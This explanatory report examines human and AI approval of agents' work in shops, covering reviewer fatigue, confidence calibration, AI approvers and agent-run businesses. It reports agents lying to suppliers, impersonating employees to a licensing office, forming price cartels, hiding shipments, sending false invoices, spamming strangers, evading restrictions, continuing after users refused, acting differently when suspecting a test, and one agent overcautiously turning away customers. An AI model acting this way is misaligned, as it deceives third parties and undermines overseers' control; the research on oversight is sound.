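A more accurate agent is usually better for the shop, even if its reviewers become less alert. Suppose errors fall from ten per batch of 200 listings to one, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80 to 60 percent because errors are now so rare. The average number of errors that reach customers falls from 2 per batch to 0.4. The reviewer now stops an average of 0.6 errors per batch, down from eight. The agent's accuracy prevents most of the errors, but the review still takes ten hours.

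### Fatigue and pressure at work

The best field evidence comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share in which reviewers asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent.

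Reviewers also wrote less, averaging 1.01 comments on specific lines of code in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but better code could too. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the code improved, reviewers were sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean reviewers had a growing backlog. The study therefore shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more bugs.

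People may also approve requests because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, and doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the agent more. One person interviewed for the study refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. The user could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit they had tried to set. People have less reason to read a request carefully if refusing it seems to achieve nothing.

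Some users stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that the approval process contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run, so even an alert expert can't make a good decision from the file's name alone.

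### What a 93 percent acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. The company cites approval fatigue as a reason for introducing auto mode. But neither this rate nor the 97 percent approval rate for single actions proves that approvers are careless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad. A careful reviewer who rejects 40 of the bad requests and 3 percent of the good ones accepts about 93 percent overall. A reviewer who rejects 7 percent at random without reading anything has the same acceptance rate but stops only three or four of the bad requests.

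*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures. Under its scheme, a bank can't classify an agent as needing approval for each important action based on the agent's settings alone. The approval log must also show that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent falls into a more autonomous category. Each of these measures can mislead, and the paper, a working draft, has no data on how well they work.

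| Measure | Sign of real checking | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviewers take long enough to open the source | A request may stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Edit rate | Reviewers change some proposals | They may polish the wording and miss a false fact |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers refuse some proposals | A very accurate agent gives them little to refuse |
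| Planted errors caught | Reviewers reject most of them | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. The firm adds a wrong proposal to the queue, such as one that gives the wrong wattage for a kettle, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. The software keeps the proposal from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it.

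A firm needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate with much precision. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If the reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent. The errors should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. Nearly everyone would notice a kettle priced at $1, so catching that error is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a colour the agent had invented.

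Anthropic ran a similar test on the model that replaces human approvers. The model missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17 percent isn't comparable to the 40 percent that Yan's participants let through, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore left out any unwanted actions that nobody noticed.

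### Remedies that researchers have tested

Planting errors can improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each letter appearing in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added displays that always contained one of the letters, and showed the students where it was after they answered. In an experiment with 32 students, the share of letters they found in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant increase in false alarms.

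The improvement was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. In another experiment, students who saw extra displays with only one of the letters got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. A shop that plants only wrong colours may therefore get better at catching those but not false safety claims.

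Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected cancer no better with planted cases added than when two people screened each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was giving people a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

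According to Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. An "approve" button that stays grey for five seconds is therefore unlikely to do much by itself. Studies disagree about whether a second reviewer helps with rare targets, and adding one doubles the cost of review.

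*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests further measures, including rotating reviewers between tasks and training them in the errors to expect. It also recommends that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve, because careful reading doesn't remove the pressure to approve it. For example, a sales manager who needs one more promotion to meet a monthly target is a poor choice to approve the agent's discounts.

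### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people often can't do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the blame can fall on the employee who was supposed to catch the error rather than on those who chose the system.

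Businesses can make the same mistake. A shop might let its agent write health claims because an employee approves each one, even if that employee has eight seconds per claim and no test report. Amazon's terms for AI-written listings raise a similar concern, since sellers who use the text agree that they have reviewed it, whether or not they had time to. A version of this problem also arises in data protection law, under the test of whether a person's part in a decision was "meaningful".

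The usual reply is that bad oversight needs better design. Vaccaro and colleagues take this view of their own results and say researchers should look for ways to divide the work so that people and AI each do what they do best. The gains on bird photographs and from planted targets show that improvement is possible. Even the people in Yan's experiment who judged every action stopped 60 percent of the unrequested ones, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead.

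Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they rely on it. A firm can test its own oversight by planting errors in the approval queue before it gives the agent more to do. If reviewers catch few of them, the firm shouldn't treat the approval step as a reason to let the agent make risky decisions.

Review can be worth its cost even when the reviewer misses most errors. Under the cost rule, a reviewer who catches only 27 percent of errors prevents an average loss of $27 for each health claim checked, and each check costs 50 cents. But 73 percent of the false claims would still reach customers, so the shop should keep the review and also stop the agent from writing new health claims, for example by limiting it to wording that an expert has already checked.

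### When approval works

Approval is most likely to catch errors when requests are few and the reviewer is an expert who can check a specific fact, has enough time, and has the power to refuse. An order for 5,000 kettles can meet all these conditions. The buyer sees such an order perhaps twice a year, can compare it with past sales and the factory's quote, and can cancel it without having to explain a missed target.

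A review of 200 new listings on a Friday afternoon meets none of these conditions if the approver has never seen the products and the shop has promised to publish all the listings by five o'clock. Sending fewer requests would help only if the shop also changed who reviews them and what that person can see.

If six of the 200 listings contain a claim about safety or compatibility, the shop could send those six to the buyer who knows the products, with the supplier's certificate attached and the relevant line marked. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour, compared with ten hours to skim the whole batch. If a certificate is missing, the buyer should be able to hold back that listing without delaying the rest.

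## Whether agents know when to ask

If six of 200 listings need an expert, the firm needs a way to pick out those six. It can set a rule, such as sending the expert every listing with a safety claim, or it can let the agent ask whenever it is unsure. Letting the agent ask doesn't require listing the dangers in advance, but it works only if the agent tends to be unsure about the decisions it gets wrong.

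### Calibration and ranking

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is 90 percent sure of each of 100 kettle colours, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the agent is overconfident, and a shop that publishes all 100 will have 40 wrong colours instead of the ten it expected.

An agent's confidence scores can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding which decisions to check. Suppose an agent gets 80 percent of its listings right and gives every listing a confidence score of 80 percent. The scores are accurate on average, but a reviewer can't use them to tell which listings are wrong. The agent also has to give lower scores to the decisions it gets wrong. Researchers measure this as the probability that a random correct decision has a higher score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

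Both are harder in tasks with many steps. If an agent is right 98 percent of the time at each of ten independent steps, it completes all ten without an error only about 82 percent of the time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) adds that tools and websites introduce uncertainty from outside the model, and that the cause of a failure is harder to find in a long series of steps.

### How confident agents are in failed work

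*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The researchers also asked for an estimate before the work began.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Ranking score before the work | Ranking score after the work |
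|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across all the methods in the study, 62 percent of the estimates for failed attempts were 70 percent or higher. A firm that had people check only work rated below 70 percent would have missed most of the failures.

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the ranking and may have made it slightly worse, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one case, an agent that had read only the task gave a 45 percent chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent, which saw a plausible solution, gave 82 percent, but the solution failed. Human reviewers made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

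A drop in confidence during the work was no more useful for predicting failure. Confidence fell in 97 percent of Claude's attempts and 71 percent of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Stopping an agent whenever its confidence drops would therefore interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded.

All three models date from late 2025 and have stronger successors. A model that solves more tasks can't overestimate its success rate by as much, but it doesn't necessarily get better at telling which of its attempts failed.

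Overconfidence is the easier problem to correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it under all three methods it tested, and advises against treating an agent's scores as probabilities before adjusting them against real results. If a shop's records show that listings rated 95 percent were right 80 percent of the time, it can read a score of 95 as 80. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't help the shop tell which listings are wrong.

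Training can improve the order too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small open model for accurate confidence as it worked through simulated tasks. If the agent states confidence c, and Y is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward is

**1 − (c − Y)²**

Agents can be trained with a reward for stating their confidence accurately. Under this reward, an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores an average of 0.76 if it states 60 percent confidence and 0.67 if it states 90 percent. In simulated household tasks, this training cut the average gap between confidence and results from 42 points to below 12. In a simulated online shop, it raised the ranking score from 0.46 to 0.85.

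Part of that second gain may be less impressive than it looks, because a formula using only the number of steps and the length of the agent's output scored 0.80. The trained agent was also better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A shop could use such an agent to decide which products to give to an employee from the start, but would have less reason to rely on it to find bad listings among those it had finished.

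### Missing facts and unknown rules

An agent can often notice when a fact it needs is missing, such as the kettle's colour for a listing when the supplier's spreadsheet leaves it blank. Wang and colleagues tested something similar with a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time, but it wasn't given the deadline. It then received packets of documents, some containing the deadline and others only decoys, such as old drafts. It recognised the deadline in all 91 packets that contained it and rejected all 276 that didn't.

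The researchers had designed the documents to make this possible, and the agent knew which fact it needed. In ordinary use, agents don't always notice when they lack context, and users have to interrupt them to supply it.

An agent can also fail to ask because it has never considered a rule that applies. Suppose Mochi Kids, the children's clothing shop, has an agent list its catalogue on a new marketplace. The agent is 99 percent sure that each description is correct, and it may be right about all of them, but one of the brands forbids its retailers to sell there. Every field is filled in and nothing in the task suggests that anything is missing, so the agent has no reason to ask. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the agent's estimate is about whether each description is accurate, not whether the shop is allowed to list the product.

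The firm therefore has to choose in advance some situations where the agent must ask, however sure it is. Hsu and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which an agent handles a whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a preset hazard. In their example, an agent that monitors financial trades closes low-scoring alerts by itself but escalates every alert that involves a restricted security. A shop could similarly require its agent to ask before using a new sales channel or listing a new brand.

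Agents do not always stop at explicit limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions in some cases, with minimal real-world impact. A shop that wants its agent to ask before using a new sales channel should withhold access to that channel until an employee agrees.

### Searching, asking or carrying on

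Even when an agent notices that a fact is missing, asking at once may not be the best choice. In Wang and colleagues' model, purchasing agents share a manager who is available only some of the time, so an agent has to weigh waiting for an answer against searching old records.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it suggests that the fact isn't in the records. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the fact and, if they do, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21 percent chance, and after four failures, 4 percent.

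For an agent with no other work left, the best policy sets two thresholds for failed searches, one for when to ask the manager and one for when to stop searching while it waits for an answer. In the paper's example, an agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on how bad it is to interrupt the manager. If an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If an interruption is as bad as eight periods of delay, the agent should first search three times.

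An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, since the answer can arrive while it does that work. A firm that judges its agents by how few questions they ask would discourage some useful questions.

The manager also has to choose which question to answer first. In the paper's example, purchase A is urgent, and there is a 75 percent chance that its missing fact is in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and the chance is 10 percent. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a purchase C, which is even less urgent but has a missing fact that only the manager knows, the manager should answer B first. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free to answer C.

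The best order has reversed even though neither A nor B has changed, so no method that scores each question separately can always be right.

The paper's policy calculates the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then uses the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, it cost on average 18 percent less than always asking about the most important task first, 29 percent less than searching once and then asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order.

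Coordination between agents accounts for little of that saving. On average, the paper's coordinated policy did only 1.1 percent better than one that estimated costs for each task separately, though the advantage grew to about 12 percent when 48 tasks shared one person. A small shop with three agents can therefore get most of the benefit by weighing the cost of another search against the cost of a question.

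The model's biggest assumption is that the manager's answers are always correct. If one answer in ten is wrong and a wrong answer costs $400, errors add an average of $40 to the cost of each question, which the model leaves out. Another assumption is that anything a search finds is correct, although records can be out of date, like the wiki behind one of Amazon's outages. A third is that agents always know which fact is missing and never act on a guess. The 18 to 31 percent is therefore a saving in delay, searching and interruptions, and doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes.

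### Approval by a second AI

A firm that is short of reviewers can have a second AI approve the first one's work. Anthropic has tried this in its coding agent's auto mode and in its shop experiment, Project Vend, where it used an AI manager. A second AI can work at night, doesn't get tired and can check many items at once. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, an agent's review of a programming solution cost about $0.23, and the solutions changed an average of 107 lines of code.

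The weakness is that an approver built on the same model is likely to make the same mistakes, such as reading "s/s" as silver.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

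**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, only 1 percent of false claims would get past both. In tests of 15 open models, which used one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At those values, 4.2 percent of false claims would get past two models from the same family, and 3.3 percent would get past two from different families.

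The second model is still useful in this example, since it stops more than half of the false claims that the first one accepts, but choosing it from another family helps by less than one percentage point. The difference was also small in the actual tests, where pairs of models from different families both accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. A second method of reading the verdicts gave 8.9 and 8.4 percent, so mixing families made no consistent difference. A firm should therefore look first for an accurate approver, and only then for one from a different family.

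Adding more approvers has the same limitation. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges and calculated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did little or no better than its best member.

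As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Telling approvers to look for faults can make them more sceptical. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to find bugs, the share of failed solutions that the agents rated at least 70 percent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 percent, and the cost per review rose to $0.52. One agent had rated a one-line change 85 percent likely to work, but an agent looking for bugs rated it 25 percent because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. However, the instruction lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so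 it didn't help GPT tell them apart.

A shop can also test a model for contradictions without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask separately whether the kettle holds more than 1.6 litres and whether it holds 1.6 litres or less. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. The shop still needs an outside record to catch a model that consistently gives the wrong capacity.

### Agents in teams

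Firms sometimes split a job among several agents. One might extract product data, for instance, while another writes the descriptions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams can check less than an agent working alone.

In one test, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. The researchers compared a single agent's choices with those of a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all built on the same Claude model.

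The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second test, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a model will behave well in a team because it behaves well alone or in a team on a different task.

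Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, and less likely to try to fix a harmful result when they found one. Some treated the problem as another agent's responsibility. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

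Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements before work began. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent. The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

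A shop could apply this by making one agent responsible for the whole product page and letting it hold the page back. If the title gives the kettle's capacity as 1.5 litres and the data field gives it as 1.7, that agent has to resolve the difference, even though other agents wrote both.

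## What happened when agents ran whole shops

Most of the tests described so far gave an agent one task at a time. In a few public experiments since 2025, an agent has made most of a shop's decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and how to treat customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, set up most of these shops, and people did a different share of the work in each.

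### Project Vend, phase one

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the companies called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

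The shop lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* traces the steepest loss to metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and colleagues began ordering them too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

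Customers also talked the agent into giving them discounts and some free items. One employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount, since 99 percent of the shop's customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person.

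The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, although employees tried hard to persuade it. They could much more easily persuade it to give them a better price.

### Project Vend, phase two

The shop did better with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most.

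Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay, so a person still had to approve every purchase. This protected the shop against bad purchases, but not against bad discounts, refunds or gifts, which need no payment to a supplier.

To control discounts and giveaways, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager still granted most of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer. It refused more than 100 and granted about eight times as many, a rejection rate of about 11 percent, compared with 7 percent for Claude Code's users. Neither rate proves that the approver checked requests carefully.

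The manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Each refund or credit gives up an item's full price, not just part of it as a discount does. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager, which used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The customers, who were employees, were also growing tired of pressing for deals.

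Some of the remaining mistakes were legal. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for onions in January. The manager proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price rose above that, and receive the difference if it fell below. If onions had reached $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

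In the other case, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agent also had no authority to hire anyone. Again, a colleague had to point out the problem. Both cases fit the earlier finding that agents don't ask about a rule they haven't considered. In the onion case, a second agent built on the same model missed the rule too.

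Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's staff had become easier customers by then, so the newsroom was probably a harder test of whether the agent could refuse requests.

### Andon Market and the dismissal of a worker

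In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. Luna hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they are paid even if Luna runs the shop badly.

When SFGate, a local news site, visited the shop in September 2026, it found no customers and a business losing money fast. Barmann sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026).

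In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Human approval before action suits a decision like this because it is rare, serious and easy to check against the record of shifts. The case does not settle whether the law would have let Luna decide alone.

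However, people did more than approve the recommendation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but lost track of it, and somebody had to remind it of the rules. Pandey also notes that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. A firm that relied on Luna to raise such problems by itself might have waited much longer, so the case is better evidence that an agent can prepare a personnel decision than that it can manage staff.

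### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with a budget of $21,000. Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, hired the staff and ordered the supplies. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona on Slack.

Mona handled much of the setup well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Lichtenberg adds that the café passed a government labour inspection.

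Routine ordering went worse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By mid-May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on one-time setup costs.

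Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of it unless its software supplies one. This kind of error is probably easier to fix than bad judgement. In Project Vend, the agent sold fewer items at a loss once its inventory system showed what they had cost. A café's ordering tool could show the last three orders of gloves and the number left, or reject any order that exceeds two months' use.

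Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had the same trouble with memory when about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests open at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. The journalists had less success persuading it to break rules. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and a forged letter on hotel stationery didn't change its answer.

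Mona's most serious reported failure was dishonesty towards a public authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another employee's name. Software that held every email to an authority until an employee had read it would have been more reliable than an instruction.

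The café still wasn't profitable in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue. The café took in roughly $200 a day in its first month, so sales have fallen unless customers now spend more than $20 each.

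Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail, not as a commercial venture. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson is more confident about vending machines. He told Fortune in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's machine, but he gave no sales or profit figures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions but relied on the company's staff for restocking and could ask them for help with ordering.

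### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine, so it can compare many of them under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, negotiates and orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. No person approves anything, and the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

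Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three new models to the results in late September. The table shows these and some earlier models.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
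| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's balance.

Some models made part of their money by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5 also took part in price cartels when models ran competing machines. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that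 it made the number up. It found that GPT-6 Astra scored high without ever lying.

A real supplier might stop dealing with a customer who lied, and a real customer could complain to a regulator or leave a bad review. The score is only the money in the bank after a year, so it misses any harm to the firm's reputation that takes longer to appear. The simulation also has no employees to manage, no licensing office and no colleagues who spend months looking for ways to get free items such as tungsten cubes.

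A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November after suspecting all year that it was in a test. It remembered details from the paper about the benchmark, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. Its low rank may partly reflect caution in a test rather than how well it would run a real vending machine.

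### Real businesses run by newer models

Later experiments used stronger models and gave people less to do, but lasted only a few days. In July 2026, the research company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, an unlocked computer and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours the app had 66 users, up from 61, and no new revenue. The agent's cash had fallen to $250.50, and Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447.

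*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September test in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, but it couldn't take back the spam.

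The experiment closest to the current state of the art began on November 30, 2026. Andon Labs had three of the strongest available models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five businesses each. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. This time Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

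Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. The revenue and average losses below come from Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

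These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Although the businesses were supposed to run without human help, Astra asked for help 21 times, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon rarely asked for help, but it promised customers things it didn't yet have and entered false birth dates on two sign-up forms, whereas Fable refused to enter a false date.

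Neither Astra nor Neon struck a good balance between asking for approval and acting alone. Astra caused the least trouble but sold nothing, and Neon interrupted people least but made false statements in the firm's name, so a firm that chose its agent on either measure alone would choose badly.

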